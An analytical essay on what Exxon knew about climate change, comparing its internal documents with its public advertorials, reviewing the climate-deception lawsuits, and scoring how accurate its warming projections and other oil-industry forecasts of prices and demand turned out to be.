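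Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts about whether warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts about the human role in documents from 1995 or earlier, because the IPCC had not yet reached those conclusions. Nearly all the internal documents are that old. If those doubts are counted, 11 of the 18 internal documents contain both acknowledgment and doubt of human-caused warming, and another 4 contain only doubt. So 83% of them contain some doubt, close to the 88% of advertorials (23 of 26). A defender of Exxon could fairly say that the company had been doubtful in private as well as in public.

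The private and public doubts were different, though. In 1982 Exxon's scientists saw no unambiguous evidence that the Earth was already warming and thought nobody was likely to detect a trend before 1995, but they did not doubt that more carbon dioxide would warm it. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil told readers that "scientists cannot predict with certainty if temperatures will increase". The share of documents that acknowledge human-caused warming at least in part is a better comparison, because it doesn't depend on the exemption. That share is 78% for the internal documents (14 of 18) and 19% for the advertorials (5 of 26).

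The study has other weaknesses. The internal documents are those that journalists and the company chose to release, so they may not be typical of the files. The researchers almost certainly knew which documents were advertisements when they classified them, which could have biased their judgments. Most seriously, nearly all the internal documents date from before 1990 and nearly all the advertorials from after about 1995, so the difference between them could reflect a change in the company's views. But its scientists' journal articles from the late 1990s and early 2000s still acknowledged the warming, while advertorials from the same years cast doubt on it.

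Exxon objected that the study treated two companies as one. Before they merged in 1999, the advertorials were Mobil's and the internal documents were mostly Exxon's, so a contradiction between them wouldn't show that Mobil was insincere. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes answered that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research, that Exxon had spread doubt too, and that the doubt continued after the merger. They also searched for more advertorials and found that, of the 39 that took a position between 1989 and 2004, 28 (72%) expressed doubt. Mobil's private view appears in a 1995 primer that it helped write for the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group of companies opposed to emissions cuts. The primer concluded that the arguments of climate contrarians were unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil told newspaper readers that the science was too uncertain to act on.

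ExxonMobil's advertising after the merger is easier to judge, because the company had a single management. In 2000 it ran an advertorial titled "Unsettled Science", with a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic, from the work of the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin. Keigwin called the company's use of the data "very misleading", since the temperatures had no bearing on whether humans were warming the planet.

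The chief executives made similar claims. Lee Raymond said in 2000 that scientists did not yet understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions or to justify drastic measures. At the time Haroon Kheshgi, the company's principal climate scientist, was helping to write the IPCC's 2001 report, which found that humans had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. In 2013 Rex Tillerson still said that the main cause of climate change was uncertain. His narrower claim, that nobody could project the future climate with much certainty, is more defensible, because scientists still disagreed about how much warming to expect.

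### Strategy and sincere doubt

The French documents give the clearest evidence that executives spread doubt as a strategy. In 1993 Francis Girault, Elf's director of strategy, proposed to the board that the company promote the idea that "there are scientific doubts about the greenhouse effect" and support well-known scientists who could help its case. Elf was then fighting a European tax on carbon and energy, and Girault recommended raising these doubts because they were useful to the company, though he may also have believed them.

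Exxon's Duane LeVine gave similar advice in 1989, in a strategy paper for the industry's international environmental association. He recommended stressing the uncertainties in the science and the cost of acting on it. The association wanted governments to delay significant controls until researchers could verify that the climate was changing. But Exxon's scientists had pointed out in 1982 that by the time the effects were measurable, they "might not be reversible".

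Tramier remembered the period differently. He said that the French companies, which had little expertise, agreed that they "didn't know enough" to justify taxes or emissions cuts, and "let Exxon do the rest". They may well have been sincere, since a manager can accept that the planet will warm and still think a tax premature, which is partly a judgement about costs. But if Tramier is right, Elf was relying on the expertise of a company with the same interest in the answer, which was a poor way to test its doubts.

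### Exxon's defence, and the New York case

Exxon usually replies that those who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions", and it cites its scientists' publications as proof that it hid nothing. The publications are a good answer to the charge that Exxon suppressed its research, but Supran and Oreskes don't make that charge. They object to how the company described climate science to people who would never read the journals. The publications strengthen that objection, because each paper that acknowledged human-caused warming is further evidence that someone at the company knew better than to believe its advertisements.

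Exxon also cites its victory in a New York court in December 2019. The state's attorney general had accused it of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate regulation when planning projects. Justice Barry Ostrager found that the state had not proved that any of Exxon's statements would have misled a reasonable investor, and he praised the diligence of its staff. He did not decide whether Exxon had misled the public about climate science. He wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he did not mean to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

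### What the lawsuits have to prove

More than two dozen cases now accuse oil companies of misleading the public (Kusnetz 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). What the plaintiffs must prove about a company's knowledge depends on the legal claim. In most American states, someone who sues for fraud must show that the defendant knew a statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the victim relied on it. For negligence, it is usually enough to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. Under many consumer protection laws, plaintiffs need only show that a statement was likely to mislead, whatever the company believed.

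None of these claims requires a company to have known more than the scientific community did. If Exxon had the same understanding as independent scientists, as it says, a court could readily find that it foresaw the harm. But this argument also helps Exxon, because if anyone could have learned the truth from public reports, a county that claims it was deceived must explain why it didn't learn it, and why it waited so long to sue.

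Plaintiffs are still obtaining documents. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts attorney general's court filings include previously undisclosed papers on the company's internal deliberations. In Oregon, a judge ruled on 2 November 2026 that most of Multnomah County's suit against ExxonMobil and others could go ahead, including its claims of fraud and negligence. The county, which is seeking more than $51 billion, alleges that the companies knew for decades that fossil fuels would change the climate (Multnomah County, 2026). The ruling allows it to try to prove this.

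The US Supreme Court could end many of these cases without anyone deciding what the companies knew. On 5 October 2026 it heard *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County*, in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor for the local costs of climate change. The Court is considering whether federal law rules out state-law claims over injuries allegedly caused by the effects of greenhouse gas emissions on the global climate. It also asked both sides whether it had jurisdiction, since the case has not yet gone to trial.

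The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued that Boulder was using state law to regulate emissions everywhere. Kevin Russell, for Boulder, told the justices, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers" (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with the suits against tobacco companies and opioid manufacturers, but suggested that Boulder's theory depended on blaming the companies for excessive emissions. If the case is about pollution, earlier rulings favour the companies and what they knew may never come up, whereas a deception case depends on the kind of evidence that historians have been collecting.

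Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reported that most justices appeared sceptical of Boulder, while ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) described a Court searching for consensus. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so the Court could split 4–4, which would let the case continue in Colorado. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026, but a decision should come before July 2027, according to *Climate Change and State Authority*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. If Boulder wins, it will still have to prove at trial what the companies knew and whom they misled.

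## How accurate Exxon's warming projections were

Exxon's scientists projected global warming about as accurately as university and government scientists did. Supran and colleagues showed this by scoring the projections against the temperatures that followed, which nobody had done systematically for an oil company before. Others have since drawn larger conclusions from the study, some of which the scores don't support.

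### Which projections the researchers scored

The researchers began with the 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications from the earlier study of Exxon's candour. They kept only those that gave both projected temperatures over time and the levels of carbon dioxide or other causes of warming used to project them. This left twelve documents, of which seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five were peer-reviewed publications from 1985 to 2003.

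Some documents gave separate projections for high, middle and low emissions, and the researchers counted each one, for a total of sixteen. They digitized the printed graphs and compared each projection with the average of five temperature records, from the year of publication to 2019, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner.

Only one of the sixteen projections, a graph in the 1982 briefing for managers, seems to be the work of Exxon's staff alone. Four came from outside the company, including one from the IPCC's 2001 report. The other twelve came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, and eleven of those had academic co-authors. Seven of the eleven came from a model that the Exxon scientist B. P. Flannery developed with Martin Hoffert to study how the oceans slow warming by storing heat. The remaining four came from a later model that also traced where emitted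 carbon dioxide goes and how far the sea rises.

### Two ways to compare a projection with what happened

The researchers took their two measures from *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020), which assessed academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007. The first measure is warming per decade, the slope of the straight line that best fits the temperatures. Someone planning a sea wall would care about this measure, but a good model can score badly on it. A member of that study's team explained on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) that a model with perfect physics would still project the wrong temperature if its makers assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did. The true figure was a little over 410.

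The second measure compares warming with the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, which scientists measure in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide, the researchers used a standard formula:

Forcing = 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)
From 340 to 410 parts per million, roughly the rise between 1982 and 2019: 5.35 × ln(410 ÷ 340) = 1.0
For any doubling: 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.7

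Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from 300 to 600 parts per million adds as much forcing as going from 600 to 1,200. Scientists therefore express the climate's response in degrees per doubling of carbon dioxide. The researchers calculated this by dividing the warming by the change in forcing and multiplying by 3.7. If the temperature rose by 0.5 °C while the forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre, the response would be 1.85 °C per doubling.

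Climate sensitivity, the figure people quote most often, is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, once the oceans have stopped taking up extra heat. Over a few decades the Earth warms less than that, because the oceans are still absorbing heat.

The 1985 paper by Hoffert and Flannery shows why both measures are useful. They ran the same model, with the same physics, on three emissions paths. On warming per decade, the middle path had a skill score of 99%, the highest of all sixteen projections, while the high path scored 28% and the low path 64%. Relative to forcing, the three scored 89%, 92% and 77%.

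### The results

Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04, and the eighteen independent projections averaged 0.19 °C, give or take 0.03.

The researchers called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. On warming per decade, ten of the sixteen passed. Two of the other six projected too much warming and four too little. Relative to forcing, twelve passed. Hausfather and colleagues got similar results for the independent models, of which ten out of seventeen passed on the first measure and fourteen on the second. (They left their most recent projection out of this test because it covered too few years.)

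Projections with wider error bars pass more easily because they overlap with more possible outcomes. A projection of between 0 and 1 °C of warming per decade would pass but be useless. If each of Exxon's graphs and tables counts once, ten of twelve passed on warming per decade, and the two that failed had no error bars.

The skill score doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on the size of the error. The baseline is no change in temperature, so its error is the warming that took place. A score of 67% means the projection missed by about a third of that warming.

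| Projections | Skill on warming per decade | Skill relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 that Exxon's scientists reported | 67% | 67% |
| 12 from models they built or ran | 72% | 75% |
| 4 from outside the company | 51% | 43% |
| 3 from outside, without the one from 1977 | 76% | 73% |
| 18 independent projections | 69% | 69% |
| 3 by James Hansen of NASA, 1988 | 38–66% | 28–81% |

The two rows for outside projections are simple averages of the published scores. Supran and colleagues describe the company's own models as "especially skillful", and the first three rows seem to support this. But the gap between Exxon's own projections and the ones it borrowed comes almost entirely from one borrowed graph that scored poorly. Without that graph, the borrowed projections did slightly better than Exxon's own on the first measure and slightly worse on the second.

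Hansen's projections are famous because he presented them to Congress in 1988. His middle scenario overestimated the warming by about 54%, largely because he expected other greenhouse gases, such as methane, to build up faster than they did. It scored 48% on warming per decade and 79% on warming relative to forcing. His low scenario scored 66% on the first measure and 28% on the second. It assumed that forcing would stop rising after 2000, and Hausfather and colleagues point out that the second measure is unreliable when the assumed forcing differs so much from the actual forcing.

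### The graph that was worse than nothing

The bad graph is the earliest, which James Black showed to Exxon's management committee in 1977. Its skill score on warming per decade was −22%, meaning that its error was 1.22 times the warming that occurred. (The published table has 22%, apparently without its minus sign, since the range beside it is −55% to −4% and the average of 67% works only if the score is negative.) The projection was too high, so it showed the planet warming a little over twice as fast as it did. A forecast of no warming at all would have had a smaller error, though in the more dangerous direction.

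Black had taken the projection from outside the company. Exxon's internal study *Controlling the CO2 Concentration in the Atmosphere* (October 1979) appears to have repeated it, with the warning that the quantitative effect was "very speculative". That caution about the number was justified, though ExxonMobil's lawyers have since stressed that a summer intern wrote the study.

The first warming projection that Exxon's executives saw was one of the least accurate they were ever shown. It came from the same kind of outside source as the accurate ones, and in 1977 nobody in the room could have told from the projection itself that it was less accurate.

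### Where the 1982 graph's warming came from

The 1982 graph is the best candidate for a prediction of Exxon's own. It scored 82% on warming per decade but narrowly failed the consistency test. It shows 1.3 °C more warming at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450. Supran and colleagues contrast this with Rex Tillerson's 2015 remark that nobody really knew how the effects of those two levels would differ, because the models were "not that good".

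The same two numbers also give the warming per doubling that Exxon's planners assumed:

ln(600 ÷ 450) ÷ ln 2 = 0.415, so the rise from 450 to 600 is 0.415 of a doubling
1.3 ÷ 0.415 = 3.1 °C per doubling

That is almost exactly the 3 °C that Charney's committee had published in 1979, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The text that accompanied Exxon's graph gave the same figure and range and credited them to the most widely accepted calculations, according to the copy that ExxonMobil's lawyer filed in a Massachusetts court (Anderson, in *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*). Exxon's planners had almost certainly combined their own estimate of future carbon dioxide, which depended on the company's energy forecasts, with an already published estimate of how much warming it would cause.

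The graph's score relative to forcing was only 37%, which suggests that its accuracy was partly luck. Its response of 3.1 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide was about 1.6 times too strong for a projection over a few decades, because it left out the delay from the oceans. The planners wrote that the oceans could delay the warming by a few decades and that the graph did not account for this. The projected temperatures were still close because the planners assumed that forcing would grow more slowly than it did. Hausfather and colleagues found the same two errors in several academic models of the 1970s, which left out the ocean delay and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

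### When the warming would show, and how much carbon was left

Supran and colleagues also checked Exxon's predictions of when scientists would be able to tell human-caused warming from natural variation. Eleven Exxon documents from 1979 to 1985 gave estimates, and the middle one was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it could discern a human influence on the climate, and repeated this more confidently a few years later. The estimate was therefore good, though 1995 is at the edge of its range.

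The predicted date of detection is a softer test than the temperature scores, because the researchers had to infer a year from the wording of each document and "detected" is a matter of judgement. The documents also gave wider ranges than the median suggests. Climate Files' *1982 Memo to Exxon Management about CO2 Greenhouse Effect* quotes the briefing as putting detection at 1995, or at 2020 if the models overestimated warming. The date was not Exxon's own idea either. Roger Cohen, who ran a theoretical research laboratory at the company, told a colleague it was "generally believed" that the first clear warming would appear around 2000 (Cohen (1982)).

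The company's scientists also predicted the carbon budget, the amount of carbon people can still emit before warming passes a limit, in this case 2 °C. Five of their studies from 1982 to 2005 imply a budget of 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon for the years 2015 to 2100. More recent calculations give 442 to 651 billion. Supran and colleagues call the company's estimates reasonable, and their range does contain the modern one. But at about 10 billion tonnes a year, roughly the 2015 emission rate, the low figure would last 25 years and the high one more than 70, so a government could have used the estimates to justify very different policies.

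Black's 1977 briefing also included a graph of the last 150,000 years on which carbon dioxide pushes the Earth into a "super-interglacial", hotter than at any time in that period. The climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell had published the graph four months earlier. Its timescale was too long for the researchers to score, but it was broadly right, and it contradicts Exxon executives' later claims that scientists in the 1970s expected an ice age.

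### Did Exxon do better than public science?

Naomi Oreskes, one of the three researchers, told the university's news service that Exxon's forecasts were "often more skillful" than those that independent scientists made at the same time (Harvard Gazette's *Exxon disputed climate findings for years. Its scientists knew better*). The journal article concludes more cautiously that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists. If Oreskes were right, Exxon's predictions would have been useful even to someone who had read all the public ones.

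The skill scores can't show whether Exxon's projections were more accurate than other scientists', because they compare each projection with "no change", not with other projections. For illustration, if the planet had warmed by 0.18 °C per decade, the actual average projections of 0.20 °C for the company and 0.19 °C for academics would have been off by 0.02 °C and 0.01 °C.

Company's error: 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02
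Academics' error: 0.19 − 0.18 = 0.01
Company's skill against "no change": 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.18 = 89%
Company's skill against the academics: 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = −100%

The same projection looks excellent against the first baseline and useless against the second. If the planet had warmed by 0.20 °C per decade, the company's error would be zero and its skill would be 100% against either baseline. At 0.195 °C, the company and the academics would be equally wrong, and the company's skill against the academics would be 0%. A change of 0.02 °C per decade in the observed warming is enough to move that skill from one extreme to the other, and the averages are uncertain by 0.03 and 0.04 °C. So these data can't show that Exxon had an edge over public science, but they can't rule out a small one either.

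Comparing projections from the same years also doesn't show that Exxon's were more accurate than independent ones. Ten of Exxon's sixteen projections date from 1980 to 1985, and their average score for warming per decade was 69%. Three independent projections from 1981 averaged 82%, including one by Hansen's group that scored 93%. In the 1990s, Exxon's scientists scored 97% and 93% on this measure, against 63% to 73% for three independent projections. Relative to forcing, though, the independent projections scored higher on average. The two studies behind these scores also ended their comparisons in different years, 2019 and 2017, and there are too few projections to rank the two groups. Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming* calls Exxon's projections "just as good — and sometimes better", which is about right if one adds that they were sometimes worse.

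News reports often compared Exxon's average score of 72% with the 38 to 66% for Hansen's three 1988 scenarios. This comparison flatters Exxon, because two of those scenarios have among the three lowest scores for any independent model. Exxon's average would have looked ordinary next to Hansen's 1981 projections.

Stephen Humphreys, an international lawyer at the London School of Economics, went further than Oreskes. He told Chemistry World that Exxon "knew more" about human-caused climate change in the 1980s than anybody else, and that its scientists understood the subject almost a decade before the UN's did. But the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, did not exist until 1988, and its job was to review published research. In 1982, Cohen said that Exxon's results agreed with a "clear scientific consensus" and cited a National Research Council report. A House subcommittee also held a public hearing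 on the greenhouse effect on 25 March 1982 (House Committee on Science and Technology's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982)), a week before the date on Exxon's technical review.

Reginald Newell of MIT had proposed that extra heat at the equator would mostly evaporate water instead of raising the temperature, which might greatly reduce global warming. Cohen's group at Exxon tested this with a simple climate model and found that Newell was right about the equator, but that the poles would warm more to compensate, so the global average still fell within the consensus range. The group planned to publish this useful result. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* accurately describes the work as confirmation. Confirming a result makes it more credible, but it doesn't give the people who confirm it foresight that others lack.

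Cohen also argued that the research would give Exxon "the credentials required to speak with authority in this area", according to the full letter, which Anderson filed. Exxon did gain those credentials, and Lee Raymond later used them to argue against the conclusions the scientists had reached.

### Is "no change" too easy to beat?

By 2003, the planet had been warming for a quarter of a century, and someone who assumed this would continue would probably have scored well without using any physics. The published scores don't show whether the later projections beat that assumption. They are also noisy, because a few unusually hot or cold years can change the trend over a short period. The 1997 projection covers only thirteen years, and its score relative to forcing could be anywhere from −43% to 80%.

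For the early projections, "no change" is a fairer baseline. In the 1970s, as Hausfather and colleagues note, scientists thought the world had been cooling for a few decades, so a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have projected further cooling. "No change" is also the right baseline for testing Raymond's public claim that nobody could make reasonable predictions about the climate. If he had been right, Exxon's projections should have done no better than assuming no change, yet fifteen of the sixteen did better.

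### One planet, sixteen projections

A projection describes only what would follow from an assumed path of emissions, so a defender of ExxonMobil could say that the company never forecast anything. Hausfather and colleagues accept that projections are conditional, but treat them as predictions when the scientists meant the scenario to be realistic and the real forcing turned out similar. This seems fair. The objection matters less for judging blame than for judging forecasting skill, because a manufacturer who knows that a product will do harm if people keep buying it has reason to warn them even without a sales forecast.

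Showing forecasting skill takes repeated success, and Exxon's sixteen projections are closer to one or two successes than to sixteen. Eleven of them came from just two models, and nearly all were tested against global temperatures from the same years. If the climate had responded less to carbon dioxide than scientists thought, most of the sixteen would have failed together, along with most of the independent projections. The record is strong evidence that Exxon's scientists understood how carbon dioxide warms the air, but it hardly bears on whether the company could predict anything less governed by physics.

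### Hindsight and missing graphs

The study began after Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist at the Potsdam Institute, took one of Exxon's projections from an earlier paper by Supran and Oreskes, plotted observed temperatures over it and posted the match on Twitter. The three researchers then set out to make a more rigorous comparison. Starting from a striking match makes it easy to fool oneself, and a writer on the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2023) asked whether they had left out charts that did not fit.

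The researchers included every projection they could find in the public documents that met their criteria, and the 1977 graph is evidence that they didn't drop the embarrassing ones. They couldn't include projections that ExxonMobil has never released. But the company is a defendant in many lawsuits that depend on what it knew, so if its files held respectable projections of little or no warming, it would have good reason to publish them. Its failure to do so is fairly good evidence that there were none, though old files also get lost.

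The scores depend on temperatures up to 2019, which nobody had in 1982, so we can't use them to judge how confident Exxon's scientists had a right to be. Supran and colleagues say that the uncertainty in the company's projections was about 21% either way, close to the 16% for independent ones, and that the scientists therefore did not stress uncertainty as the executives did. But 21% is the margin of error on the average of all sixteen projections, and individual scientists were much less sure than that. Cohen, for example, gave the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as 3 °C, plus or minus 1.5, which is 50% either way.

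However, none of their ranges included zero. A scientist who expects between 1.5 and 4.5 °C of warming is sure that it is coming but very unsure how bad it will be. Raymond publicly doubted that humans were warming the planet at all.

### From a model to a belief

Scientists can run a model without believing its results. The same blog writer argued that models "are research tools not forms of evidence" and wondered whether Exxon's scientists regarded theirs as serious predictions or as exploratory. He was inclined to excuse whatever the company said in the 1980s and 1990s, because the IPCC still stressed the uncertainties in 1996.

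Exxon's 1982 briefing for managers called its range for the warming "our best estimate", which suggests that the company believed it, and in 1985 Flannery described the company's modelling as "state of the art". The IPCC's doubts in 1996 were about how much of the warming so far was due to humans. It had already said in its first report, in 1990, that continued increases in greenhouse gases would warm the planet.

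It is harder to infer what the company believed from what its scientists believed. At a conference in 2023, Supran and colleagues said that by the 1980s Exxon "already knew how much global warming the company's products were likely to cause". "Knew" is too strong, because the top of the projected range was three times the bottom. The projections also covered the whole world's emissions, of which Exxon's products accounted for a small share. Managers had a sound estimate, with the reasons for it, from people they employed to make it.

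Managers could also accept the estimate and think it no cause for alarm. ExxonMobil's lawyers stress passages that the Massachusetts attorney general left out, some of which reflect this view. According to the 1982 briefing, serious climate problems were "not likely to occur until the late 21st century", and major changes in energy use would be premature. In a 1981 note, the company's researchers expected the effects by 2030 to be "well short of catastrophic". Nobody has scored these judgements, which would be difficult because people disagree about what counts as serious. Exxon's good scores for temperature don't show that its views on the consequences were equally good.

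A company that sincerely held these views could have told the public that the planet would probably warm by a few degrees but that the company saw no need to hurry. Mobil and ExxonMobil instead questioned whether anyone could know that the planet would warm.

### The researchers' own interests

Like Exxon, two of the study's three researchers have a stake in the answer. Supran and Oreskes have given unpaid help in climate lawsuits, and the law firm Sher Edling, which represents several of the plaintiffs, once paid Oreskes as a consultant. The firm said the payment was for three and a half hours' work in 2017, and the researchers said it played no part in the study. A grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for some of Supran's work. ExxonMobil had earlier accused Oreskes of a "blatant conflict of interest".

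The researchers used a method that Hausfather and colleagues had devised without any oil company in mind. The IPCC used the Hausfather study and the same two measures in its 2021 report (IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*). Bias could still have entered through particular choices, such as the baseline or the comparison with Hansen. ExxonMobil has the resources to check the scores, but it gave its usual reply to the study and didn't dispute them.

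The researchers' interest is easier to see in what they told reporters. Supran told the Harvard Gazette that they had "totally unimpeachable evidence" that Exxon had predicted global warming accurately. The evidence is good, but someone who heard only the press interviews would think Exxon had predicted warming better than the world's climate scientists.

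## How well oil companies forecast prices, demand and technology

A climate review by Exxon's planners, dated 1 April 1982, included a graph that accurately predicted warming. On 2 May that year, the company abandoned a huge fuel project because its forecasts of oil prices and costs were wrong. The two cases are a good first test of whether an institution that predicts one thing well can be trusted to predict another.

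### Exxon's plan for synthetic fuels

In 1980 Exxon thought that oil would become scarce, and it published a paper on synthetic fuels, which are made from coal or from oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. The company projected that early in the twenty-first century American demand for oil and gas would exceed domestic production by 15 million barrels a day, according to the abstract of National Journal's *You know that synfuels are for real*. Exxon wanted to fill the gap with synthetic fuels instead of imports, with 8 million barrels a day coming from shale in and around western Colorado and 7 million from coal, according to High Country News' *We've seen this movie before*.

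That was partly a proposal, so it would be unfair to judge it as a forecast. But Exxon's chairman, Clifton Garvin, did make a forecast in Time's *Some Setbacks for Synfuels*, where he said the company thought the country would get 4 or 5 million barrels a day from shale and coal by the turn of the century. In 2000 the country got practically none.

Exxon bought 60% of the Colony Shale Oil Project in Colorado in 1980. Colony was the largest venture of its kind and would have produced 45,000 barrels a day, so Exxon's plan for 8 million barrels a day would have needed about 178 plants of that size. Resources' *Synfuels* attributes Exxon's withdrawal to a cost estimate that had more than doubled and to oil prices that had stopped rising. People in western Colorado call the day Exxon left "Black Sunday" (Gulliford, 1991, *The Oil Shale Boom & Bust in the American West*).

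Earlier calculations for such plants had assumed that oil prices would rise steadily. Instead, the price American refiners paid for an imported barrel fell from about $37 in 1981 to about $14 in 1986. High prices had led drivers and factories to use less oil and companies to drill in places that were previously too expensive, such as the North Sea.

Exxon had committed $1 billion to synthetic fuels worldwide, so it probably believed its forecast. But Inside Climate News' *Highlighting the Allure of Synfuels, Exxon Played Down the Climate Risks* reports that the company glossed over how much carbon these fuels emit while lobbying for them.

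By coincidence, American shale now does yield over 8 million barrels a day. But this oil is already liquid, and drillers free it by fracturing the rock. Exxon had a different process and a different rock in mind, so the matching number doesn't show that its forecast was right.

### The carbon dioxide in the 1982 graph

Exxon's planners based the projected carbon dioxide levels in the climate review on the company's own long-range energy outlook, the "21st Century Study". The review put carbon dioxide at 340 parts per million, up 8% in 25 years, according to *Secret Exxon research from 1982 reveals some startlingly accurate predictions for today* (2019). The graph shows a level of about 415 parts per million in 2019, read by eye, and the actual level was about 410.

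Exxon's error: 415 − 410 = 5
Error of "no change": 410 − 340 = 70, so Exxon's skill is 1 − 5 ÷ 70 = 93%
Error of extending the 25-year trend: 410 − 377 = 33, so Exxon's skill is 1 − 5 ÷ 33 = 85%

The second baseline is harder to beat than the first. An even harder one would extend the faster growth of the late 1970s, about 1.5 parts per million a year, which gives about 395 parts per million for 2019. Exxon's skill against that baseline is about two thirds. The planners' forecast was good by any of these standards. World emissions from fossil fuels roughly doubled between 1982 and 2019, so the planners must have expected about the right amount of burning, unless they made offsetting mistakes about how much carbon the oceans and forests would absorb.

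A company could be right about carbon dioxide and wrong about synthetic fuels because its carbon dioxide forecast hardly depended on how much synthetic fuel was produced. In *CO2 Greenhouse Effect*, an Exxon forecast from December 1980, Shaw and McCall (1980) expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2060, or by about 2065 without synthetic fuels. The synthetic fuels industry that Garvin expected therefore changed the date by only about five years. Shaw and McCall also took their energy projections from outside the company, so the credit for that forecast isn't all Exxon's.

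Steve Knisely, a summer intern at Exxon, had done nearly as well in 1979. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Exxon Confirmed Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models*, he projected that carbon dioxide would reach 400 parts per million by 2010 if nobody restrained the use of fossil fuels. The level in 2010 was about 390. Carbon dioxide was one of the easier things to predict, which seems a likelier explanation for his accuracy than a special talent for forecasting.

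### Later company outlooks

Oil companies still publish long-range outlooks, but few can be checked yet because most of their figures are for 2040 or 2050. Electric cars are an exception, because the world has already passed some of the forecasts. ExxonMobil once expected about 65 million electric cars on the road in 2040, and raised this to about 100 million in 2017. There were about 58 million at the end of 2024. Sales in 2025 exceeded 20 million, about a quarter of all new cars, according to the *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that oil-importing countries founded in 1974. The world therefore passed ExxonMobil's original figure about fifteen years early. In 2017 BP forecast 100 million by 2035, and the world will probably reach that years early too.

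In *Don't Believe the Oil Companies' Phoney Forecasts*, Greg Muttitt (2017) of the campaign group Oil Change International called the outlooks of BP, ExxonMobil and Shell "self-serving descriptions of the futures" that companies want investors and policymakers to believe in. He was right that they would underestimate electric cars. It is harder to say whether self-interest was the reason, because the IEA, which does not sell oil, made the same mistake. In 2016 it expected about 30 million electric cars by 2025, less than half the actual number. It did expect more than 150 million by 2040, though, so its forecast was closer than ExxonMobil's.

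BP has also erred in the opposite direction. In two of the three scenarios it published in 2020, oil demand never returned to its pre-pandemic level, but demand had passed that level by 2023. BP had just announced that it would cut its own oil production, so a shrinking market suited its strategy. If self-interest did affect its outlook, an outsider would have needed to know BP's plans to correct for it.

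BP could fairly reply that its scenarios aren't forecasts, as Shell says of its own. But a company that publishes several incompatible scenarios without probabilities can't be proved wrong, so it can't build a track record of accurate forecasts.

Companies also forecast how much oil their own fields will produce. They have the best data for these forecasts and a strong reason to make them accurate, since they use them to decide whether to invest billions. Even so, Nesvold (2022) reports significant biases in forecasts for fields off Norway. If companies' forecasts are biased even where errors cost them money, self-interest can't be the only thing that distorts their forecasts.

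### The record of the energy agencies

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the federal government's statistical agency for energy. By law, its forecasts don't need any other official's approval. Every few years it compares its old projections with what happened, which few oil companies do in public. The figures below, from the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), cover projections made since 1994, except those for power generation, which start later.

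| Quantity (United States) | Average miss | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 4% | 63% |
| Total energy use | 9% | 81% |
| Petroleum use | 11% | 73% |
| Carbon dioxide from energy | 15% | 80% |
| Crude oil production | 19% | 32% |
| Price of imported crude oil | 46% | 33% |
| Solar power | 46% | 20% |
| Coal power | 49% | 98% |

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), which has no stake in coal, overestimated coal power 98% of the time. Some of the errors arose because its main projection assumes that laws won't change. Congress repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar that the EIA had assumed would expire. The agency never forecast what Congress would do, but anyone who used the projection as a forecast would have been misled.

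The assumption about laws can't explain the errors on shale. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that oil and gas production grew faster than the agency had projected, mainly because drillers got better at fracturing shale. The agency's projections had generally included an optimistic case, which assumed more oil and gas in the ground and faster technical progress, but even that was often too low. The main projections it made from 1998 to 2018 showed the United States as still a net importer of petroleum in 2020, but the country became a net exporter in late 2019.

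Oil price forecasts have not always erred in the same direction. An older edition of the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* compares two groups of projections. In one, 68% of the oil price projections were too high and the average miss was 53%. In the other, 36% were too high and the average miss was 21%. Lowering official price forecasts to correct for the errors of the 1980s would therefore have been the wrong adjustment for most later forecasts.

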